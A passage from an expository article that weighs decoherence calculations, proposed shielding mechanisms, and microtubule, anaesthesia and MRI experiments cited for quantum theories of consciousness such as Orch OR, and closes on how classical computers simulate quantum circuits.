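| Ion at 14 nanometres | 6 × 10⁻⁸ s | The tube's radius and typical ion spacing |
| Dipole instead of charge | 4 × 10⁻⁵ s | A computer model of tubulin |
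| Dielectric constant of 10 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ s | A rough estimate |

Hagan and colleagues give their result as 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is close enough for an estimate this rough. Supporters still use the recalculation to answer Tegmark, as *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (2025) does.

Most of the gain comes from the femtometre separation, which is questionable. In Hameroff and Penrose's account, the nuclei shift by a few femtometres because electrons shift by about a nanometre. Nearby ions also respond to the electrons' charge, so the larger shift should determine how fast the ions pick up information. With s at one nanometre, the time in the last line of the table falls from 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹ seconds. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, used the dipole formula with distances similar to Tegmark's and got about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds.

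Another problem is that the calculation uses the dipole of a single tubulin, while a 25-millisecond conscious moment requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins in a shared superposition. Information about any one of them would help to destroy it. In Tegmark's derivation, each nearby ion multiplies the remaining coherence by a factor of e^(−t²/2τ²). If M tubulins each have their own nearby ion, the combined factor is

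e^(−Mt²/2τ²)

so the superposition lasts τ/√M. For 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, √M is about 140,000, and 10⁻⁴ seconds becomes less than a nanosecond. The versions of Orch OR with faster collapse don't avoid this. In one example from Hameroff and Penrose, coherence has to last only 10⁻⁸ seconds, but about 10¹⁸ tubulins take part, for which the same rule gives 10⁻¹³ seconds.

Hagan and colleagues criticise Tegmark's formula for assuming that decoherence is over before the ions have moved much. That assumption is reasonable for Tegmark's estimate of 10⁻¹³ seconds, but it fails for their own estimate of 10⁻⁴ seconds, which comes from the same formula. In 10⁻⁴ seconds, a sodium ion in water diffuses nearly a micrometre, about 60 times its assumed distance from the microtubule. Moving ions might disturb the proteins less, because their effects partly average out, as happens with Fisher's tumbling nuclear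 spins, or more, because many different ions would pass close by. A new calculation would be needed to find out which.

### Ordered water and actin gel

Even 10⁻⁴ seconds is 250 times too short for a 25-millisecond computation. Hagan and colleagues therefore propose that the cell shields its microtubules. Water forms a few ordered layers on protein surfaces, and the protein actin can form a gel around bundles of microtubules. They suggest that the gel encloses a bundle during a quantum computation, then liquefies to let signals in and out. Assuming that this keeps disturbances about ten times further away, they estimate that the quantum states would last 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ seconds, a range that includes the 25 milliseconds needed.

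That is a thousandfold increase, which matches the a³ in Tegmark's formula. Their own dipole formula contains a⁴, so it would give a ten-thousandfold increase, to 0.1 to 1 second. This discrepancy matters less than the assumption behind both figures that no ion comes within about 140 nanometres. At the concentration Tegmark used, a sphere of cell fluid with that radius contains around 80,000 ions.

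Hagan and colleagues cite evidence that water near microtubules is ordered and that gels form in neurons, but no evidence that these layers are free of ions. Their argument for using a dipole even requires a cloud of ions within about a nanometre of the protein to cancel its charge. Ordered water also doesn't necessarily isolate microtubules. The molecules in ice are highly ordered, but they still vibrate and can carry away information.

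Hagan and colleagues also suggest that quantum error correction could run along the spiral rows of tubulin around each microtubule. They don't say how it would detect errors or how many it could correct, so the suggestion doesn't yet change the estimate of how long quantum states could last.

By 2014 Hameroff and Penrose considered the question of the gel moot, because experimenters had reported electrical resonances in microtubules without any gel. They equate a resonance at 10 kilohertz with a coherence time of 10⁻⁴ seconds. But a resonance's frequency is how fast something oscillates, not how long a superposition lasts, and classical objects such as bells also resonate.

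### Does the formula get temperature wrong?

In Tegmark's formula, decoherence time is proportional to the square root of temperature, so it is shorter at lower temperatures. Hagan and colleagues consider this a sign that the theory behind the formula is wrong, since physicists normally cool quantum devices to make coherence last longer.

The √T comes from a choice Tegmark made about the nearby ion. Before he made it, the formula was

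τ ≈ ħa³ / (N g q² s Δx)

where Δx is the uncertainty in the ion's position. An ion with a more uncertain position is subject to a wider range of forces, which speeds up decoherence. Tegmark didn't know Δx, so he used the smallest value that the uncertainty principle allows for an ion with ordinary thermal motion:

Δx ≈ ħ / √(mkT) ≈ 0.008 nanometres

At lower temperatures the ion's momentum is less uncertain, so the minimum uncertainty in its position rises and the formula gives a shorter time. The position of an ion drifting through warm fluid is much more uncertain than this minimum, and if Δx were one nanometre, decoherence would be about 120 times as fast. Tegmark's use of the minimum therefore makes his estimate of the decoherence time too long, if anything, which favours his opponents.

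Rosa and Faber found that the formula fails very close to absolute zero, where Δx is no longer much smaller than the distance to the ion, as the formula assumes. For a sodium ion 14 nanometres away, the two lengths become equal at about a ten-thousandth of a kelvin. Below that temperature, Rosa and Faber derive a different formula with T in the denominator, so cooling lengthens coherence, as it should. The objection identifies a real limit of Tegmark's formula, but that limit is irrelevant to a brain at 310 kelvin. Between the freezing point of water and body temperature, √T changes by less than 7%.

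Rosa and Faber conclude that decoherence rules out Orch OR's gravitational collapse, but they still think the brain could use quantum states. They suggest that decoherence itself produces consciousness. They acknowledge that without gravitational collapse, Penrose's case for a non-computable mind would fail.

### Pumping energy into microtubules

A laser produces coherent light at room temperature because a power source keeps replacing the energy it loses. Hagan and colleagues suggest that the cell's chemical energy could sustain coherence in microtubules in a similar way, if it arrives faster than decoherence acts. They propose that this energy could come from GTP, a molecule that tubulin breaks down.

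The idea goes back to the physicist Herbert Fröhlich, who in 1968 considered a set of coupled vibrations that receive energy from outside and lose heat to their surroundings. *Hamiltonian Dynamics and Fundamental Phenomena in Biophysics* explains how the energy can collect in the slowest vibration. The number of energy units in that vibration, whose frequency is ω₁, contains the factor

1 / (e^((ħω₁ − μ)/kT) − 1)

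The quantity μ rises as the energy supply increases. As μ approaches ħω₁, the denominator approaches zero and the number becomes very large. Most of the added energy then goes into one collective vibration, a state called a *Fröhlich condensate*.

Replacing lost energy would not be enough for quantum computing. It can keep many molecules vibrating in step, as it does with the light waves in a laser beam, but a qubit has to preserve a superposition with particular amplitudes. Once the surroundings carry information about whether the qubit is 0 or 1, adding energy does not remove that information.

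The chemist Jeffrey Reimers and his colleagues set out to improve Orch OR by simulating how its proteins would move, but they concluded that Fröhlich condensation could not support the theory, according to Zyga's *Study Rules Out Fröhlich Condensates in Quantum Consciousness Model* (2009). They distinguished weak, strong and coherent condensates. In the weak and strong kinds, the vibrations are out of step with each other, although the redistribution of energy can still affect how proteins behave. Orch OR needs the coherent kind, which the simulations showed would require temperatures of up to 100 million kelvin and would stay coherent for less time than a single vibration takes.

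Hameroff and Penrose replied that the simulation treated a microtubule as a one-dimensional chain. An earlier simulation of a two-dimensional sheet had found vibration patterns whose peaks matched the places where other proteins attach to microtubules. Such a match would be evidence about how microtubules vibrate, but classical vibrations can form such patterns too, so it doesn't answer the objection about how long coherence lasts.

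Reimers's team also objected that tubulin cannot switch shape as the theory required. They found that the switch is an irreversible chemical reaction rather than a back-and-forth vibration. Hameroff and Penrose agreed that using GTP to drive such shape changes would take too much energy and produce too much heat. They now say that tubulin need not change shape significantly, and that electric dipoles in its electron clouds, or magnetic dipoles from spins, could serve as qubits instead.

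This weakens the earlier reply to Tegmark, which said he had ignored superpositions of protein shapes and named GTP as an energy source. Hameroff and Penrose still cite the recalculation, but they give its result as 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ seconds, ten times longer than in the original paper.

In *The revised Penrose–Hameroff orchestrated objective-reduction proposal for human consciousness* (2013), Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues respond that the new version doesn't specify a qubit. The attraction between electron clouds comes from brief fluctuations, whereas a qubit needs two definite states that it can occupy and combine. They add that processes involving electron motion usually lose coherence within 10⁻¹⁴ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds. The longest of these times is almost a billion times shorter than 25 milliseconds. Nuclear spins can stay coherent far longer, but Hameroff and Penrose don't say which nuclei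 they mean or how those nuclei would work as qubits inside microtubules.

Hameroff and Penrose also cite photosynthesis as evidence that living things can sustain coherence at warm temperatures. Reimers told Zyga that coherence there lasts only a few picoseconds (10⁻¹² seconds). That may be long enough to affect how energy moves between neighbouring molecules but is far too short for a computation that spans thousands of neurons.

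Experiments have since revived interest in Fröhlich's idea. In 2015 researchers shone terahertz radiation, which lies between microwaves and infrared light, on a protein and saw one of its spiral sections compress. The change lasted for microseconds to milliseconds, thousands of times longer than heating could explain. AIP Publishing's *Quantum Coherent-like State Observed in a Biological Protein for the First Time* (2015) presented this as Fröhlich condensation. *Probing the existence of non-thermal Terahertz radiation induced changes of the protein* more cautiously describes terahertz effects other than heating as "rather unexplored and controversial". Even if the interpretation is correct, the protein was not necessarily in a superposition for as long as it stayed compressed. The energy also came from a laboratory source rather than from a cell.

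### Stapp's theory, which accepts fast decoherence

The physicist Henry Stapp (2000), in a paper with the same title as Tegmark's, accepted that superpositions in the brain vanish almost immediately, and built a theory that doesn't need them to last. In this theory, conscious attention has a physical effect on the brain, but the brain doesn't act as a quantum computer.

Stapp starts with the calcium ions that trigger a neuron to release its signalling chemicals. Each ion passes through a channel about a nanometre wide. Confining it so tightly makes its sideways velocity uncertain, by about 1/300 of its normal thermal speed. By the time it has travelled the 50 nanometres to the trigger site, its position is uncertain by

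50 / 300 ≈ 0.17 nanometres

which is about the size of the ion. Whether it hits the trigger is therefore uncertain, and so is whether the neuron releases its chemicals. Decoherence quickly turns this into a set of separate classical possibilities, each with its own probability. With many such events, the brain's state becomes a huge collection of possible patterns of activity.

This calculation assumes the ion travels in a straight line. In water it constantly collides with molecules, so heat makes its arrival far less predictable than the uncertainty principle does. But Stapp needs only the collection of possibilities, which standard quantum mechanics would provide anyway.

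Stapp's next step depends on an interpretation of quantum mechanics from John von Neumann and Eugene Wigner, in which conscious experience plays a part in collapse. The mind in effect asks a yes-or-no question about the brain, such as whether it is in the pattern for lifting an arm. The answer removes every possibility that doesn't fit it. A person who concentrates asks the same question repeatedly, and Stapp argues that this holds the pattern in place through the *quantum Zeno effect*.

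The effect occurs because the chance that an undisturbed quantum system leaves its state initially grows with the square of time. If the chance is 10% after a certain interval, it is 0.1% after a tenth of that interval. Ten evenly spaced measurements, each of which resets the system, therefore reduce the total chance of leaving to about 1%. In general, n measurements reduce it from P to about P/n, so frequent measurements almost freeze the system. Physicists do not dispute this mathematics.

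Stapp's equation assumes that the relevant part of the brain evolves undisturbed between questions. In a real brain, collisions and electrical forces reveal the positions of ions long before the mind could ask anything. After so much decoherence, the chance of a change typically grows in proportion to time rather than to its square. If the chance is 10% over the whole interval without questions, it is 1% over a tenth of the interval, and asking ten questions still leaves the total at about 10%. To produce the Zeno effect, the mind would have to ask questions faster than decoherence acts. Stapp doesn't suggest that it does, and he applies the theory to electrical activity slower than 40 cycles a second.

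Stapp leaves open what determines when the mind poses a question, and says that no known law of physics governs this choice. A simulation based only on known physics would therefore be incomplete. But Stapp assumes that only its physical structure makes the human brain special, and he expects other systems with a similar functional structure to behave the same way. He suggests that engineers could develop technology that uses the same effect.

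## What experiments on microtubules, anaesthesia and brain scans have found

Most estimates of how long quantum states last in the brain come from calculations. Since 2022, researchers have also reported laboratory experiments, animal studies and brain scans that supporters of quantum theories cite as direct evidence. Four different claims are at stake:

1. A quantum effect occurs in some material found in the brain.
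2. The effect occurs in living brains.
3. The effect influences what a person or animal thinks or does.
4. The effect performs a computation that ordinary computers could not feasibly simulate.

In *Conscious active inference II*, Wiest and Puniani (2025) list what supporters of Orch OR have to establish. A large quantum state of microtubules must exist in living animals at body temperature and span many neurons. Electrical activity in the neuron's membrane must be able to set this state, and the state must be able to influence the membrane. Evidence for one of these four claims is not evidence for the next, and the argument that ordinary computers cannot match the brain needs all of them. Nothing on the list requires the state to be hard to simulate.

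### Energy moving between tryptophans

Tryptophan is an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light. Within nanoseconds it usually releases the energy as light of a longer wavelength, loses it as heat, or passes it to a neighbouring molecule. Each tubulin contains eight tryptophans, so a microtubule holds thousands of them in a regular spiral.

Kalra, Benny and colleagues (2023), in *Electronic Energy Migration in Microtubules*, measured how far this energy travels. They assembled microtubules in solution and attached a dye to some of the tubulins. The dye takes energy from excited tryptophans, which shortens their glow. Energy that travels further is more likely to reach a dye molecule. By varying the amount of dye, the team calculated an average distance of 6.6 nanometres in microtubules, compared with 4 nanometres in separate tubulins. Even the distance in microtubules is slightly less than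 the width of one tubulin. The anaesthetic etomidate reduced it to 5.6 nanometres, and isoflurane to 5.8. The team repeated each measurement three to five times and considers the distances reliable only as order-of-magnitude estimates.

The standard theory of energy transfer, in which energy hops at random from molecule to molecule, predicted that it would travel only about 1.5 nanometres. Ma and Wang therefore find it more natural to suppose that the energy spreads as a coherent quantum state. Kalra and colleagues, who include Penrose and Hameroff, describe the transfer as hopping. They suggest that the standard formula fails because some of the amino acids are too close together for its approximations, and that overlapping electron clouds may speed up the transfer. The experiment didn't measure coherence, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. If the energy hops, a program can simulate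 its path with random numbers, as Kalra and colleagues did to obtain the 1.5-nanometre prediction.

Ma and Wang also cite a quantum state in microtubules that lasts about 10⁻⁸ seconds. Fluorescence lifetimes of about that length show how long energy stays in the protein. Energy can remain long after a superposition has gone, as with Tegmark's grain in water.

The anaesthetics had a real but modest effect, of 13% to 16%. In computer models, both drugs bound weakly to tubulin at 16 sites, with no clear preference among them. Kalra and colleagues think the drugs weaken the transfer by changing the electrical surroundings of the tryptophans. That would happen whether or not the transfer had anything to do with consciousness, and the team considers it "unlikely that biological systems utilize the light-harvesting properties of tubulin".

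### Superradiance

Molecules that share energy coherently can emit light faster than any of them could alone. Suppose N identical molecules, all much closer together than one wavelength of light, share a single unit of energy equally. Each has an amplitude of 1/√N for being the excited one. If their contributions to the emitted light are in step, the total amplitude is

N × 1/√N = √N

When N molecules share one excitation and their contributions to the emission have the same sign, their combined amplitude is √N times that of one molecule alone. The emission rate depends on the square of the amplitude, so the group emits at N times the rate of one molecule, an effect called *superradiance*. If half the contributions have the opposite sign, they cancel, and the group keeps its energy for much longer.

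Babcock, Montes-Cabrera and colleagues (2024), in *Ultraviolet Superradiance from Mega-Networks of Tryptophan in Biological Architectures*, calculated that microtubules should have both kinds of state. They tested this with tubulin and microtubules from pig brains, which they dissolved in a buffer and illuminated with ultraviolet light. Their measure was the *quantum yield*, the share of absorbed photons that the sample emits again:

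QY = Γ / (Γ + Γₙᵣ)

Γ is the rate at which excited molecules emit light, and Γₙᵣ is the rate at which they lose energy in other ways, such as heat. Superradiance increases Γ and so raises the yield. With light at 295 nanometres, which tryptophan is almost the only amino acid to absorb, the yield was 10.9% for separate tubulins and 14.7% for microtubules. At 280 nanometres, where the team had to correct for other amino acids, the yield was 10.6% for separate tubulins and 17.6% for microtubules. Each figure is an average over five fresh solutions of the sample.

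A second team, Gassab and Craddock (2026), partly repeated the experiment in *Engineering quantum optical responses of microtubules through tryptophan-network simulations and ultraviolet spectroscopy*. They also used pig tubulin, with ten samples of separate tubulins and five of microtubules. Craddock had also worked on the energy-transfer study. Microtubules scatter light, and scattering is easy to mistake for absorption, so the pair calculated the yield both with and without a correction for scattering.

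| Change in yield when tubulins form microtubules | 280 nm | 295 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Babcock and colleagues | +66% | +35% |
| Gassab and Craddock | +6% to +47% | −59% to +13% |

The second experiment confirmed the increase in yield at 280 nanometres. At 295 nanometres, which is a better test of tryptophan, the results did not show whether the yield rose or fell.

The increase that Babcock and colleagues measured is also too large for their explanation. Gassab and Craddock's version of the superradiance model predicts a rise of only about 5%, compared with the 35% measured at 295 nanometres. Unless the model is badly wrong, something else must have caused most of the increase. A change in the tryptophans' surroundings could have, since tryptophan's yield in different proteins ranges from about a tenth to nearly three times its yield in water. Babcock and colleagues think a fall in heat loss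 is unlikely, because tubulin seems to lose more energy this way than free tryptophan does. But they acknowledge that only measurements of how long the glow lasts, which they didn't make, could show whether Γ had increased.

Wiest and Puniani call these results "decisive experimental evidence" of collective quantum effects in microtubules at room temperature. Babcock and colleagues more cautiously describe them as pointing towards superradiance. They also simulated a centriole, a barrel of 27 microtubules that helps to organise cell division. In their simulations, its brightest state emits about 3,600 times as fast as a single tryptophan if all the tryptophans have identical energies. Random differences in those energies, about as large as the thermal energy at room temperature, reduce this to about 20 times. Gassab and Craddock found that realistic variation in the protein's shape also weakens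 the brightest states.

Nobody has observed superradiance in a living brain, where the ultraviolet light would have to come from the cells themselves. Living cells emit extremely faint light as a by-product of their metabolism, but Babcock and colleagues say the connection between this light and tryptophan networks "remains far from clear".

According to Ma and Wang, the physicist Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group found that changing the electrical resonances of microtubules in cultured neurons altered the neurons' firing. If other laboratories confirm this, it would show that microtubules influence nerve signals, but not that the influence is quantum, because classical objects resonate too.

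### Why superradiance is easy to simulate

Suppose the superradiance is real. With one unit of energy shared among N tryptophans, their state is

c₁|1⟩ + c₂|2⟩ + … + c_N|N⟩

where |1⟩ means that tryptophan 1 is excited and all the others are not. The tryptophans are entangled, but the state has only N amplitudes. A general state of N two-state molecules would have 2ᴺ, because it would also include every combination in which several molecules are excited at once, or none. For three molecules the difference is between 3 and 8. The largest centriole that Babcock and colleagues modelled has 112,320 tryptophans, so a general state would have 2¹¹²³²⁰ amplitudes, a number with over 33,000 digits. The single-excitation state has 112,320.

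Babcock and colleagues calculated the emission rates on classical computers. The standard method uses an N-by-N table of numbers and takes roughly N³ steps, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ for the centriole. At a billion steps a second, this would take about 16 days, and a supercomputer would need far less time. The simulation is efficient because the number of steps grows as a fixed power of N. The same kind of equations describes classical radio antennas that pick up and re-emit each other's waves.

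Describing a state in which the molecules share two units of energy, or excitations, would require N(N − 1)/2 amplitudes, about 6.3 billion for the centriole. That is many more than for one excitation, but the number still grows only as the square of N. It grows exponentially only if the number of shared excitations increases with the number of molecules, and even then some states have short descriptions. No experiment has found a state with many shared excitations in microtubules.

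Roeloffs and Tuszynski (2026), in *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*, nevertheless suggest that superradiance allows "bursts of quantum computation" in the brain. They reason that the light comes out in about 0.2 picoseconds, while thermal disturbance takes about 10. They also cite an estimate that superradiant protein fibres could perform 10¹³ operations a second. But emitting light quickly is not a computation, because a quantum computer also needs a way to load a problem, a sequence of operations that depends on the problem, and a way to read out the answer. Nobody has found these in a tryptophan network.

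Roeloffs and Tuszynski add that larger networks are more robust, and they think this reverses the usual rule that larger quantum systems lose coherence faster. But the simulations they rely on tested robustness to fixed differences between the tryptophans' energies, not to the changing surroundings that cause decoherence.

### Microtubule drugs and anaesthesia

Anaesthetics reversibly make people unconscious, so finding where they act could show which processes consciousness depends on. Orch OR predicts that they work by disrupting quantum states in microtubules, and its supporters expect drugs that stabilise microtubules to make anaesthesia less effective.

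In *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024), Khan, Huang and colleagues in Wiest's laboratory tested whether stabilising microtubules makes an anaesthetic take longer to work. They gave eight male rats epothilone B, a microtubule-stabilising cancer drug that reaches the brain. Before and after the treatment, they repeatedly placed the rats in 4% isoflurane and timed how long each rat took to lose the ability to right itself when placed on its back. The researchers doing the timing did not know which injections contained the drug. After treatment, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average (95% confidence interval 37 to 109), and seven of the eight took longer than before. Cohen's d, the difference divided by the variation between rats, was 1.9, which is a very large effect.

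All the sessions with the drug came after the sessions without it, so the rats might have become used to isoflurane. The team's most cautious estimate was that this could add 40 seconds, too little to explain a 69-second delay. But when they left out eight sessions with extreme results, the confidence interval for the delay fell to between 13 and 43 seconds, and 40 seconds would explain nearly all of that delay. Cohen's d rose to 5.4 in the same reanalysis because the variation shrank even more than the delay did, so a large d doesn't rule out this explanation.

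The 40-second estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and a separate group of four rats began losing consciousness slightly sooner when sessions were two days apart. But over about 70 days of less frequent sessions, those four rats, which never received the drug, also came to take 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness. An untreated group on the same schedule as the treated rats would have separated the two explanations.

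A larger study in mice, *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice* (2025), did include separate control groups. It treated groups of 11 or 12 male mice for two to five weeks, then raised the isoflurane concentration in small steps to find the level at which half the mice could no longer right themselves. A lower level means the mice were more sensitive.

| Drug | Effect on microtubules | Untreated mice | Treated mice |
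|---|---|---|---|
| Epothilone D | Stabilises them | 0.97% | 0.75% |
| Paclitaxel | Stabilises them | 0.98% | 1.05% |
| Vinblastine | Breaks them down | 0.98% | 0.74% |
| Morphine | Indirect | 0.97% | 1.16% |

Ma and Wang describe this as broadly replicating the rat study. But epothilone D, the drug most similar to the one given to the rats, instead made the mice easier to anaesthetise, by about as much as vinblastine, which damages microtubules. Only paclitaxel shifted sensitivity in the predicted direction, but the shift was small and little paclitaxel reaches the brain. The study differed from the rat experiment in species, drug and dosing schedule, so it doesn't refute the earlier result. Its control mice received plain saline rather than the solvents used for some of the drugs. Together, the studies suggest that microtubule drugs can change sensitivity to isoflurane, but they don't support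 the prediction about stabilisers.

The evidence from patients is older and weaker. Khan and colleagues describe a 2015 study of women having breast cancer surgery, some of whom had first received taxanes, a family of stabilisers that includes paclitaxel. Those women's blood pressure rose more when the surgeon made the incision, and they needed more opioid painkillers. Their heart rate and the amount of anaesthetic they received did not differ significantly. The patients also varied in their illnesses, anaesthetics and other drugs. Blood pressure and painkiller use are indirect signs of consciousness that also depend on how the body responds to pain.

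### A classical explanation and Wiest's answer

Even if microtubule drugs consistently changed the response to anaesthetics, the cause would not have to be quantum. In neurons, motor proteins carry supplies along microtubules to the synapses. A drug that disturbs this transport could change how strongly neurons signal to each other, and so how much anaesthetic it takes to disconnect brain regions. Khan and colleagues accept that their results could fit a classical theory of this kind.

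Altering something other than microtubules can also change sensitivity to isoflurane. In *Reduced Nav1.6 Sodium Channel Activity in Mice Increases In Vivo Sensitivity* (2015), a mutation that left mice with a tenth of the normal amount of one sodium channel lowered the required concentration from 1.2% to 0.74%. The review *General anesthesia and depth of anesthesia (DoA) evaluation methods in laboratory animals* (2026) identifies GABA-A receptors, which quieten neurons, as isoflurane's main target. In *Isoflurane activates the type 1 ryanodine receptor to induce anesthesia in mice*, Kanaya, Kuwajima and colleagues (2025) report that the drug also activates a channel that releases calcium stored inside cells.

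Wiest accepts that GABA-A receptors contribute, but doubts the classical explanation of the microtubule results. Isoflurane does weaken synapses, but experiments have traced this to mitochondria and the synaptic protein syntaxin 1A, and none has traced it to microtubules. Wiest also argues that ion channels and receptors cannot explain two general facts about inhaled anaesthetics. The first is that their strength closely follows how well they dissolve in olive oil (the *Meyer-Overton correlation*). The second is that doses of different anaesthetics add together. For example, half a dose of isoflurane and half a dose of cyclopropane work as one full dose, although the two gases affect GABA-A receptors very differently. Wiest thinks this suggests a single main target. A computer model of anaesthetics binding to tubulin reproduced the Meyer-Overton correlation.

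The point about synapses doesn't rule out the classical explanation of the drug studies. The experimenters altered the microtubules with epothilone, often days before the animals breathed isoflurane. Epothilone could have changed the supply of receptors or other proteins to the synapses, and isoflurane could then have acted on those proteins. That would explain the rat result even if isoflurane didn't act directly on microtubules.

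The Meyer-Overton correlation is a better argument for a shared type of binding site, but many proteins have oily pockets of the right kind. Doses could also add up because different targets all reduce communication between neurons. Even if anaesthetics do act on microtubules, the effect could be classical. Wiest points out that the same gases stop movement in plants and single-celled organisms, and takes this as a sign that microtubules are involved, since all these organisms have them. But the gases could equally be interfering with ordinary cell machinery.

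Swapping one isotope for another can change a nucleus's spin with little effect on its chemistry, as in the lithium experiments. Ma and Wang review a study in mice in which xenon isotopes with nuclear spin were weaker anaesthetics than isotopes without it. One proposed explanation involves *radical pairs*, which are two molecules that each have an unpaired electron. The spins of these electrons affect how the molecules react. That would be a quantum effect on brain chemistry, but it would involve only a few spins at a time, and an ordinary computer can simulate that.

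In a similar test in 2020, researchers deepened anaesthesia in mice by lowering the calcium level in the brain, then reversed the effect by injecting either ordinary calcium-40 or calcium-43, whose nuclear spin should disrupt Fisher's Posner molecules. The two isotopes worked equally well.

### The claim of entanglement in brain scans

In 2022 Christian Kerskens and David López Pérez reported signs of entanglement in the brains of living people. They used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which detects the spins of hydrogen nuclei, mostly in water. Their scanning sequence was designed to suppress the usual signals. According to Ma and Wang, small signals remained that rose and fell with the heartbeat. The 2022 study linked these signals to wakefulness, and a later one linked them to performance on memory tests.

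Kerskens and López Pérez used an argument from proposed tests of quantum gravity, which says that if two quantum objects become entangled only by interacting with a third system, that system cannot be classical. They took the remaining signals as evidence that the water's nuclear spins had become entangled, and concluded that some brain process had entangled them and must be quantum.

The argument depends on whether the signals show entanglement. In a published comment, the magnetic resonance researcher Warren Warren argued that ordinary causes could explain them. The brain and its blood vessels pulse with every heartbeat, which can affect an MRI signal. Nuclear spins in a liquid also influence each other magnetically over long distances, producing signals called *intermolecular multiple-quantum coherences*, which occur even in plain water. Small changes to the scanning sequence can also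 create or remove such signals.

Correlated spins are not necessarily entangled. In a typical 3-tesla scanner at body temperature, out of every million hydrogen nuclei, only about ten more point along the magnetic field than against it. The spins are therefore almost completely random, and a pair in such a state is not entangled, even if a sensitive scan detects a correlation between them.

Kerskens and López Pérez replied that they had controlled for heartbeat and other bodily effects, and called for other centres to check the result. Wiest says that Warren offered no classical explanation of the signal, but according to Ma and Wang, Warren did propose specific classical causes. Whether those causes can explain the measured signals is still disputed. As of April 2026, Ma and Wang knew of no independent, peer-reviewed replication.

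These scans are the only evidence from living human brains. If other centres confirmed that the signals show entanglement, that would establish that a quantum effect occurs in the brain. The link with wakefulness and memory would still be only a correlation, and an ambiguous one, because heart rate and blood flow also change during sleep. The scans also don't show what the brain might compute with entangled spins.

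### Experiments that could decide

The dispute over superradiance is the easiest to settle. The average time for which a sample glows is

τ = 1 / (Γ + Γₙᵣ)

Suppose the quantum yield rises from 10.9% to 14.7%. If the tryptophans emit light faster but lose energy as heat at the same rate, the glow becomes about 4% shorter. If they lose energy as heat more slowly but emit light at the same rate, it lasts about 35% longer. The change is harder to measure than these figures suggest, because tryptophans in different parts of a protein glow for different times. Gassab and Craddock also propose comparing ordinary tubulin with tubulin from *Trypanosoma brucei*, the parasite that causes sleeping sickness, whose tubulin lacks one of the eight tryptophans. Their model predicts that removing this tryptophan raises the yield by about 3.5%.

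In *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, Echternach (2026) calls for direct measurements of decoherence times in intact microtubules before anyone argues about their function. A time near Tegmark's estimate of 10⁻¹³ seconds would rule out the long computations in Orch OR, while a much longer time would show that his estimate misses something important.

The next step would be to look for a quantum signal in living tissue and test whether anaesthetics suppress it. Ma and Wang want researchers to record such signals alongside brain activity while giving several anaesthetics at different doses. If Orch OR is right, the signal should weaken as the dose rises and recover when the animal wakes. Stronger anaesthetics should weaken it at smaller doses, and chemically similar substances that don't cause unconsciousness should leave it unchanged.

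Even a perfect match would not show that losing the signal causes unconsciousness, since anaesthetics change many things in a brain at once. Experimenters would also have to disrupt only the quantum state, without altering transport, synapses or ion channels, and see whether the animal lost consciousness or performed worse at some task. Swapping isotopes is the closest available way to do this.

For the drug studies, a convincing test would compare several stabilisers in one species, use the right solvent for the controls, and state in advance whether sensitivity should rise or fall. It would also measure transport and synaptic strength, to check the classical explanation directly. For the MRI signals, Ma and Wang recommend running the same sequence at several centres on awake people, unconscious people and inanimate samples, with criteria fixed beforehand. A water-filled gel that pulses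 like a brain would be a better control than a still one, because it would include the movement Warren suspects.

All of these experiments could succeed without showing that the brain does anything an ordinary computer could not simulate. Showing that would require evidence that many spins or excitations are entangled at once, that their joint state affects which neurons fire, and that simulations leaving out most of the entanglement predict the firing wrongly.

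## Whether quantum machines can compute anything ordinary machines cannot

Even if experiments showed that the brain computes with large entangled states, it could not solve any problem that ordinary computers cannot solve in principle, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one. The simulation may take far more memory or time than anyone has, but a problem counts as computable however much of either it takes.

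### Simulating a quantum computer gate by gate

A quantum program is a sequence of *gates*, operations that usually act on one or two qubits at a time. The most direct way to simulate it on a classical computer has three steps:

1. Store the amplitude of every combination of 0s and 1s. For n qubits that makes a list of 2ⁿ complex numbers. At the start, the combination with all 0s has amplitude 1 and the rest have 0.
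2. Update the list for each gate. A one-qubit gate is a 2 × 2 table of numbers, or matrix, which multiplies each pair of amplitudes whose combinations differ only in that qubit. A two-qubit gate is a 4 × 4 matrix, which multiplies groups of four.
3. Square the sizes of the final amplitudes to get probabilities, and use a random number to choose a result.

A circuit with two qubits and two gates is small enough to work out by hand. The first gate is a *Hadamard* gate on the first qubit, which turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. The second gate is a *controlled-NOT* gate, which flips the second qubit if the first qubit is |1⟩.

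| Amplitude of | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the Hadamard | 1/√2 | 0 | 1/√2 | 0 |
| After the controlled-NOT | 1/√2 | 0 | 0 | 1/√2 |

The Hadamard gate spreads the amplitude of 00 equally over 00 and 10. The controlled-NOT gate then swaps the amplitudes of 10 and 11. The two qubits are now entangled, and a measurement gives 00 or 11 with equal probability. The simulator draws a random number between 0 and 1 and prints 00 if it is below 0.5 and 11 otherwise, so over many runs its results have the same statistics as the real circuit's.

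The difficulty is the length of the list. A complex number consists of two ordinary numbers, which at standard precision take 8 bytes each, so n qubits need 16 × 2ⁿ bytes. (A gibibyte is 2³⁰ bytes, slightly more than a gigabyte, and a pebibyte is 2⁵⁰ bytes.)

| Qubits | Amplitudes | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 kibibytes |
| 30 | about 10⁹ | 16 gibibytes |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | 16 pebibytes |
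| 300 | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ | about 3 × 10⁹¹ bytes |

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so the list of amplitudes for 300 qubits could not be stored even if every atom could hold a billion of them.

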